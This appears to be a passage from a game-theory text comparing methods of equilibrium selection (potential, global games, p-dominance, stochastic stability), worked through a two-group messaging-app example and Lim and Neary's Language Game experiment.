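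Ties of this kind are less of a problem when everybody has the same payoffs, and risk dominance then often determines which equilibrium is selected. *General Social Agents* (2025) applies a slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure to a large set of games and obtains a single equilibrium for 1,487 of them, including a payoff-dominant one in 328 games and a risk-dominant one in 1,026. For two populations with incompatible preferences, however, *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (2010) concludes that risk dominance is not enough to predict the outcome, and that one needs a model of how behaviour in each population changes over time.

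## Selecting one equilibrium among several

In the messaging app with h = (−0.3, −0.6), everybody joining, only group 1 joining, and nobody joining are all strict equilibria. Payoff dominance favours the first, while risk dominance cannot rank the first against the last. Neither criterion explains how people would reach the equilibrium it selects. Later theories add a little noise to people's information or choices and derive which equilibrium results. In many games, the result depends on the height of the potential at each equilibrium.

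### The height of the potential

The effects between the groups in the app game are reciprocal, so the game has a potential. It is

Φ = h_1·x_1 + h_2·x_2 + ½(x_1 + x_2)²,

where x_1 and x_2 are the masses that join. At the five equilibria it takes these values:

| Share on the app | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 0 | −0.045 | −0.025 | −0.03 | 0.05 |

The strict equilibria are local maxima, and the tipping points are the low points between them. Zusai proves that local maxima are stable under a wide range of adjustment processes, even when the members of a group differ, so we cannot use local stability to select one of the three. The selection rule is to take the highest maximum, which here is "everybody joins".

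If people join one at a time, each newcomer changes the potential by their own gain at that moment, multiplied by their mass. The first to join lose, because the app is empty, and the last gain. "Everybody joins" has a higher potential than "nobody joins" if the gains outweigh the losses, which happens when the average of h_1 and h_2 is above −0.5. The potential leaves out the benefit each newcomer brings to those who joined before. With h = (−0.6, −0.6), the potential of "everybody joins" is −0.1, so the rule selects an empty app although everybody would earn 0.4 on a full one.

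No player is trying to maximise the potential, so the rule of selecting the equilibrium that maximises it needs a separate justification. The rule also does not apply to games without a potential.

### Slightly noisy payoffs

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave one justification for selecting a single equilibrium, using what they called global games. They argued that people never know the payoffs exactly, and that a small amount of private uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) extends the argument from two players to a continuum of players.

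With one group, the payoff from joining is h + a. If everybody knows that h is between −1 and 0, "everybody joins" and "nobody joins" are both strict equilibria. Now suppose h could be any number, with all values equally likely, and each person sees h plus a private error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ = 0.1.

People whose signal is above 0 expect to gain from joining even if nobody else does, so they join. People whose signal is below −1 stay off. Next consider somebody whose signal is just below 0. This person thinks that about half of the others have signals above 0 and will join, which makes joining worth almost 0.5, so this person joins too. If everybody with a signal above k joins, a person with signal x expects a share G((x − k)/(√2·σ)) on the app, where G is the standard normal distribution function. Joining is then worthwhile for every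 x above the solution of

x + G((x − k)/(√2·σ)) = 0.

With k = 0 the solution is −0.15. We can then put −0.15 in place of k and repeat, and do the same from the other end:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody above this signal joins | 0 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.31 | −0.36 | −0.5 |
| Everybody below this signal stays off | −1 | −0.85 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.64 | −0.5 |

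The two runs meet at −0.5, so the only strategy that survives iterated dominance is to join if the signal is above −0.5. With smaller errors, the steps are shorter but the runs still meet at −0.5. Each run needs a starting point, so the argument requires some values of h, however unlikely, at which joining is dominant and others at which staying off is dominant.

The limit is −0.5 because a person at the cut-off thinks the share on the app is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If everybody with a signal above x joins, a person who sees exactly x expects the share on the app to equal the share of people with a larger error than their own. This person has no information about how their error compares with other people's, so every rank is equally likely, and so is every share. The average gain from joining is therefore h + 0.5, which is zero at h = −0.5. Shrinking the errors does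 not change this belief about rank, so a person at the cut-off may know h almost exactly and still have no idea whether 10% or 90% of the others will join.

Morris and Shin call the best response to this uniform belief the Laplacian action. They prove that the cut-off is exact for any size and distribution of errors if all values of h are equally likely beforehand and each person's payoff depends on their own signal. With other prior beliefs, or if payoffs depend on the true h, the cut-off holds in the limit as the errors vanish. For one group, the uniform belief gives the same comparison as the potential, since both average the gain from joining over all shares from 0 to 1.

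In the earlier stag hunt, the risky action has a payoff of s² if a share s takes it, and the safe one has a payoff of x. The average of s² over s from 0 to 1 is 1/3, so people take the risky action if x is below 1/3. This threshold is between 0.25, the threshold under the coin-toss rule, and 0.38, the threshold under Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance. Global games and risk dominance select the same equilibrium when there are two players and two actions, but not in general.

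### Two groups and whose payoffs count

We now add the same uncertain amount θ to everybody's payoff from joining the app, so members of group 1 get θ − 0.3 + a and members of group 2 get θ − 0.6 + a. We want to know what people do when θ is close to 0.

Group 1 has a lower cut-off than group 2. Somebody at group 1's cut-off has the uniform belief about their own group, so they expect half of it, a mass of 0.25, to join. Let p be the probability they give to any one member of group 2 joining. They then expect a total mass of 0.25 + 0.5p to join. Somebody at group 2's cut-off likewise expects 0.25 from their own group, but gives any one member of group 1 a probability of 1 − p of joining. The two probabilities add up to 1 because they are the chances that the difference between two signals falls on opposite sides of the same number.

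The expected shares at the two cut-offs therefore average exactly 0.5, whatever p is. At a cut-off, the gain is zero, so the expected share must equal 0.3 − θ for group 1 and 0.6 − θ for group 2. Averaging gives 0.45 − θ = 0.5, and the average cut-off is θ = −0.05:

| Standard deviation of the errors | Cut-off, group 1 | Cut-off, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.091 | −0.009 |
| 0.01 | −0.056 | −0.044 |
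| towards 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When θ is 0 and the errors are small, both groups are above their cut-offs, so everybody joins. This agrees with the potential. The groups' cut-offs converge only if h_1 and h_2 differ by less than 0.5. If they differ by more, there is a range of θ in which only group 1 joins.

Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, prove the averaging property for any number of groups and any distribution of errors. In their model, a project succeeds if participation reaches 1 − θ. Members of group g pay a cost c_g to take part and receive a benefit b_g if the project succeeds, and groups differ in how much their members' participation adds to the total. At the cut-off, a member of group g must assign probability c_g/b_g to success. The average of the groups' beliefs about participation, weighted by their influence on the total, is uniform,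 so the average probability of success is θ. In the limit, people therefore take part when θ exceeds the weighted average of c_g/b_g.

A planner with a small budget can use this to decide whom to subsidise. A unit of money lowers the cut-off most when it goes to people who add a lot to participation and have a low b_g. Other people's participation gives those with a low benefit little reason to take part, so they need money instead. Suppose two people must both invest for a project to succeed, with benefits of 10 and 5 and costs of 6 and 3. Their cost-benefit ratios add up to 1.2, and investing is risk-dominant only if the sum is at most 1. Bringing the sum down to 1 takes a subsidy of 2 for the first person but only 1 for the second. Making investment worthwhile for the second person whatever the first does would take a subsidy of 3. Sákovics and Steiner give the example of shopping malls,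 where department stores get large rent discounts because they bring in customers for the other shops but depend little on those shops themselves.

In the app game, both groups respond equally to the crowd and have equal influence, so it makes no difference which one gets a small subsidy. With h = (−0.4, −0.7), a subsidy of slightly more than 0.1 to either group moves the selected equilibrium from "nobody" to "everybody". A subsidy large enough to make joining dominant for one group, as in the previous section, would cost much more.

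### Public information, noise and the laboratory

Global games depend on information being private. Suppose a newspaper also publishes an estimate of h that everybody reads, with a normally distributed error. This estimate tells people something about what the others believe, so a person at the cut-off can no longer treat their rank as unknown. Let α be the precision of the public estimate (one divided by the variance of its error) and β that of the private signals. In the one-group game, the equilibrium is unique for every possible estimate only if

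α²(α + β) / (β(α + 2β)) ≤ 2π.

If the newspaper's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the equilibrium is unique only if the standard deviation of private errors is at most about 0.034. Halving the newspaper's error to 0.05 lowers that limit to about 0.009. So if public and private errors shrink toward zero in proportion, several equilibria eventually return.

This limits the theory, but we can also use it to predict when problems will arise and to explain why, as Morris and Shin note, traders seem to overreact when a central banker states the obvious. The reaction can be rational, because each trader learns from a public statement what the others have just heard.

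People might also talk to one another before choosing. Morris and Shin consider two players who can announce their signals. If a player who stays out does not benefit when the other comes in, there is an equilibrium in which both tell the truth and reach the efficient outcome. If that player does benefit, Aumann's objection from the stag hunt applies, and truthful announcements cannot achieve that outcome.

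The selected equilibrium may also depend on the distribution of the errors. David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner proved in 2003 that games of conformity with any number of players and actions have a unique outcome as the errors vanish, but that this outcome can depend on fine details of the errors' distribution. In the app game it does not, because the averaging property holds for every distribution. With more actions it can, and predicting the equilibrium then requires knowing the distribution, which may be no easier than choosing among the equilibria directly. Conformity also matters, since Morris and Shin show that if the gain from joining falls with the number of users over some range at the cut-off, some distribution of errors leaves no equilibrium with a single cut-off.

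The experimental evidence is mixed. Sákovics and Steiner cite ample evidence that people tend to coordinate on risk-dominant equilibria. But Szkup and Trevino, in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, find that when signals become very precise, behaviour approaches the efficient equilibrium rather than the risk-dominant one. Greater precision also moved people's cut-offs in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Szkup and Trevino suggest that people's sentiments affect how they perceive uncertainty about others. If the same held in the one-group app, well-informed people would join at values of h well below −0.5, closer to the −1 at which joining together just becomes worthwhile.

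### p-dominance and small samples

If people adjust over time and make no errors, the outcome normally depends on where they start. Some processes, however, lead to the same equilibrium from almost any starting point, and p-dominance helps to identify it. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's equilibrium action is best for them whenever they believe, with probability at least p, that all the others will play their equilibrium actions. The lower p is, the less confident players need to be about what the others will do.

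"Everybody joins" requires a confidence of 0.3 from group 1 and 0.6 from group 2, so it is 0.6-dominant. "Nobody joins" is 0.7-dominant. Neither meets the usual standard of one half or less, although the requirements for "everybody joins" average 0.45.

The standard is easier to meet in steps. Suppose members of a single group meet at random and earn

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
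|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 1** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Play 2** | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **Play 3** | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Each of the three actions is a strict equilibrium when everybody plays it, and none is p-dominant for any p of one half or less. Anybody who gives at least 1/6 probability to meeting someone who plays action 2 or 3 prefers action 2 to action 1. Once we drop action 1, action 3 is best for anybody who gives at least 2/5 probability to meeting someone who plays it. Action 3 is therefore iterated p-dominant with p = 2/5.

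Daisuke Oyama, William Sandholm and Olivier Tercieux showed in 2015 that such an equilibrium attracts almost every starting point if people respond to small random samples of what others do. With samples of two in this game, people play 1 only if both people they see play 1, so action 1 dies out. After that, anybody who sees at least one 3 plays 3, so action 3 takes over as long as some people play it at the start.

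We can try the same process on the app, although it has two groups. Suppose each person looks at three random people and joins if the share of users among them makes joining worthwhile. Group 1 members join if they see at least one user, and group 2 members if they see at least two. If a share a of the population is on the app, the share of people who would choose it is (3a − a³)/2, which is larger than a whenever a is between 0 and 1. Everybody therefore ends up on the app, however few users it starts with. With samples of four, group 1 members need to see two users, and an almost empty app stays almost empty. The selection therefore depends on people knowing very little about what others choose, which may be realistic for an app but not for choices that people can look up.

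### Rare mistakes

In the most widely used approach, people usually choose best responses but occasionally make mistakes. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob proposed one version in 1993. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, proposed another, in which people respond to incomplete information about past play. The population never settles permanently, because eventually enough people make mistakes at once to move it from one equilibrium to another. If mistakes are very rare, though, the population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium, which Young calls stochastically stable.

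To find it, count the mistakes that each move requires. Suppose that everybody reconsiders in every period and errs with the same small probability ε:

| Move in the app game | Share of the population that must err |
|---|---|
| From "nobody" to "only group 1" | 30% |
| From "only group 1" to "everybody" | 10% |
| From "only group 1" to "nobody" | 20% |
| From "everybody" to "only group 1" | 40% |

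In a population of N people, a move that needs 30% of them to err has a probability of about ε to the power 0.3N. When ε is tiny, a move that needs fewer errors is therefore far more likely. For each equilibrium, we add up the percentages of people who must err in the steps that take the population there from the other two. The sums are 30 + 10 = 40 for "everybody", 40 + 20 = 60 for "nobody" and 30 + 40 = 70 for "only group 1". The equilibrium with the smallest sum is stochastically stable, so everybody joins.

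Counting mistakes can select a different equilibrium from iterated p-dominance. In the three-action game, action 2 has the smallest sum. The smallest share of mistakes that moves the population away from action 3 is 3/8 playing action 1, which makes action 2 the best response for everybody. Moving from action 2 to action 3 takes mistakes by 2/5 of the population. So mistakes lead to action 2 in the long run, while small samples lead to action 3.

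Counting also treats a costly mistake as just as likely as a cheap one. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, explains that if people instead respond to noisy payoffs and reconsider one at a time, we have to consider the depth of an equilibrium's basin as well as its width. Under the logit rule, the probability of an error falls exponentially with its cost. The difficulty of a move is then the drop in potential on the way to the tipping point:

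- 0.045 from "nobody" to "only group 1"
- 0.005 from "only group 1" to "everybody"
- 0.02 from "only group 1" to "nobody"
- 0.08 from "everybody" to "only group 1"

The sums are 0.05 for "everybody", 0.10 for "nobody" and 0.125 for "only group 1". They differ by exactly as much as the potentials do, so the logit rule always selects the equilibrium with the highest potential.

James Bergin and Barton Lipman made the most damaging objection in 1996. They showed that if the probability of a mistake can vary with the state in any way, each strict equilibrium is stochastically stable for some choice of probabilities. The equilibrium that the theory selects therefore depends on its assumptions about how people make mistakes, so those assumptions need to be justified.

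### Two groups with different favourites

Mistakes are especially interesting when two groups prefer different conventions, as in Neary's Language Game. Each person chooses one action, a or b, to use with everybody else. Two people who choose different actions get nothing. If they both choose a, a member of group 1 gets α and a member of group 2 gets 1 − β. If they both choose b, they get 1 − α and β, respectively. Both α and β are above one half, so group 1 prefers a and group 2 prefers b.

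When a share s of the population plays a, group 1's gain from playing a is s − (1 − α) and group 2's is s − β. With α = 0.7, β = 0.6 and groups of equal size, these gains are the same as in the app game, so every method in this section that uses only gains selects "all a", just as it selected "everybody joins". Both groups liked "everybody joins" best in the app game, but here group 2 earns 0.4 under "all a" and would earn 0.6 if everybody played b.

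Each group keeps its own convention in the long run if it takes more errors to leave coexistence than to return to it. Let group 1 have a share m of the population. Moving from coexistence to "all b" requires a share m − (1 − α) of the population to err, and the reverse move requires 1 − α. The first share is larger if α > 1 − m/2. By the same reasoning for group 2, coexistence also requires β > 1 − (1 − m)/2. Two equal groups both need a preference above 0.75, and a group with 30% of the population needs one above 0.85.

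In the previous section's game, the two groups were equally large and had opposite preferences of equal strength, which both correspond to 0.65 here. If players make rare mistakes, "all A" and "all B" are equally likely in the long run, and "each group its own" almost never occurs. That equilibrium also ranks last by potential. Harsanyi and Selten's theory, however, selected it.

Neary finds that selection depends on group size, the strength of preferences and the speed at which each group adapts, and that a group never loses by growing or adapting faster relative to the other. Speed can reverse the outcome. Let group 1 have 70% of the population, with α = 0.55 and β = 0.72. If everybody reconsiders at once, the sums are 47% for "all a" and 53% for "all b", so "all a", which the majority prefers, is selected. Now let group 2 react first, and suppose that, starting from "all a", just over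 28% of the population, all from group 1, play b by mistake. Group 2 now prefers b and switches before group 1 corrects its mistakes. This leaves less than 45% on a, so group 1 prefers b as well. The population moves from "all a" to "all b" in one go, which lowers the sum for "all b" to 30%, and "all b" is selected instead.

The outcome also changes if people can tell which group they are facing and use a different action with each. Each group then settles on its favourite action among its own members, and only the action used between groups remains to be determined. With α = 0.7, β = 0.6 and equal groups, mistakes lead to a between groups, because 40% of a group must err to move play away from a, but only 30% to move it away from b.

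### Two hundred rounds of the Language Game

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, ran the Language Game with 240 students in Hong Kong. Each of the twelve sessions had 20 players and 200 rounds. After each round, students saw how many people had chosen each action, but not which group they belonged to. There were three versions of the game, with four sessions each:

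| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in groups 1 and 2 | 11 and 9 | 12 and 8 | 15 and 5 |
| α and β | 0.57 and 0.67 | 0.58 and 0.71 | 0.58 and 0.80 |
| Equilibrium with the highest potential | all b | all b | all b |
| Equilibrium selected by equally likely mistakes | all b | all a | all a |
| Convention that eventually emerged | all b | all a | all a |

The assumption that mistakes are equally likely predicts all three results, and the potential predicts only one. But the students' mistakes were not equally likely. About 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round, and the rest were deviations. When a was best for everybody, members of group 2, who dislike a, deviated in 18% to 35% of their choices, and members of group 1 in 1% to 7%. When b was best, group 1 deviated more. Students deviated about half the time if they had just deviated, and 3% to 4% of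 the time otherwise. In exit surveys, some students said they had deviated to show that they were unhappy with the current convention.

The logit rule fit the data poorly. Under this rule, deviations become more common as the payoff loss from deviating shrinks, but no session's estimates had the signs this requires for both the best response and the alternative. Newton also interprets experiments on coordination games as support for best responses plus partly intentional deviations. But Lim and Neary calculate that purely intentional deviations would favour "all b" in all three games, which did not happen.

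Where play began may be a simpler explanation for the final conventions. In Game 1, sessions began close to coexistence, with on average 9.5 of the 11 members of group 1 and 0.75 of the 9 members of group 2 playing a. From coexistence, the number of people who must deviate to tip everybody towards a is two in Game 1, two in Game 2 and one in Game 3. To tip everybody towards b, it is two, four and seven. If the other games also opened near coexistence, the final conventions in Games 2 and 3 may depend more on which convention took fewer deviations to reach from there than on any long-run comparison. However, each session moved between the equilibria's basins of attraction at least five times, and one did so 27 times, so the early conventions did not simply persist. But deviations became rarer as the rounds went on, and Sandholm points out that if mistakes die away, a population may stop moving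 between equilibria, in which case no equilibrium is selected.

### How long selection takes

Twenty people can move from one convention to another within an hour, but the wait grows very quickly with the size of the population. If each person errs with probability 5% in each period, it takes about 3,000 periods on average for six of 20 people to join an empty app by mistake in the same period. With 100 people, 30 must err together, which takes about 10¹⁵ periods. Predictions based on stochastic stability would therefore be irrelevant for a city or a country over any time span we might care about. Sandholm concludes that modellers would usually do better to start from history.

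Waiting times are much shorter if people respond only to their neighbours. In a model by Glenn Ellison, people stand in a circle and each plays a coordination game with the two people next to them. For an app with one group and h = −0.4, joining is worthwhile if even one neighbour is on the app. One person joining by mistake can then lead everyone in the circle to join, however many people there are, whereas a person who leaves when everyone else is on the app soon returns.

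With two groups, the network can also change which equilibrium is selected. Neary shows in *Multiple-group games* that the structure of connections affects which equilibria of the Language Game are stochastically stable. For example, suppose that members of groups 1 and 2 alternate around a circle in the app game, with h = (−0.3, −0.6). Members of group 1 join if at least one neighbour has joined, and members of group 2 only if both have. Swapping the groups and also swapping joining with staying off leaves these rules unchanged. Equally likely mistakes therefore cannot favour everybody joining over nobody joining on the circle, although they do favour everybody joining when everybody interacts with everybody else.

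### Choosing a method

All these methods agree on the app game, except for risk dominance without payoff dominance. They disagree on the game with a fast minority. Written as an app, it has h = (−0.45, −0.72) and a first group with 70% of the population:

| Method | Equal groups, h = (−0.3, −0.6) | 70% and 30%, h = (−0.45, −0.72) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | everybody | everybody |
| Risk dominance, with Harsanyi and Selten's rule for ties | only group 1 | only group 1 |
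| Highest potential, or vanishing private noise | everybody | nobody |
| Equally likely mistakes, everybody reconsiders at once | everybody | everybody |
| Equally likely mistakes, group 2 reconsiders first | everybody | nobody |
| Samples of three people | everybody | nobody, unless over 91% have already joined |

In the second game, the potential of "everybody joins" is only 0.031 below that of "nobody joins". With a margin that small, the details of how people learn and make mistakes determine the outcome, so a modeller who cannot observe those details should report both equilibria.

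Global games suit decisions that many people make once, at about the same time, with their own information and no convention to follow. Bank runs and currency attacks are the standard applications. Before using the result, we should check how much of the information is public, since a published rating or a widely watched price can restore the other equilibria. In games like the app, with two actions and reciprocity, the potential quickly gives the same answer.

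Mistake counting suits small or local populations that play the same game many times, such as the traders in one market. Using it requires evidence about who makes mistakes and when, and laboratory evidence suggests that the people who dislike a convention are the ones who deviate from it. A large population with no convention yet can settle on one quickly when each person sees only a few others, and how many others each person sees may matter more than the exact payoffs.
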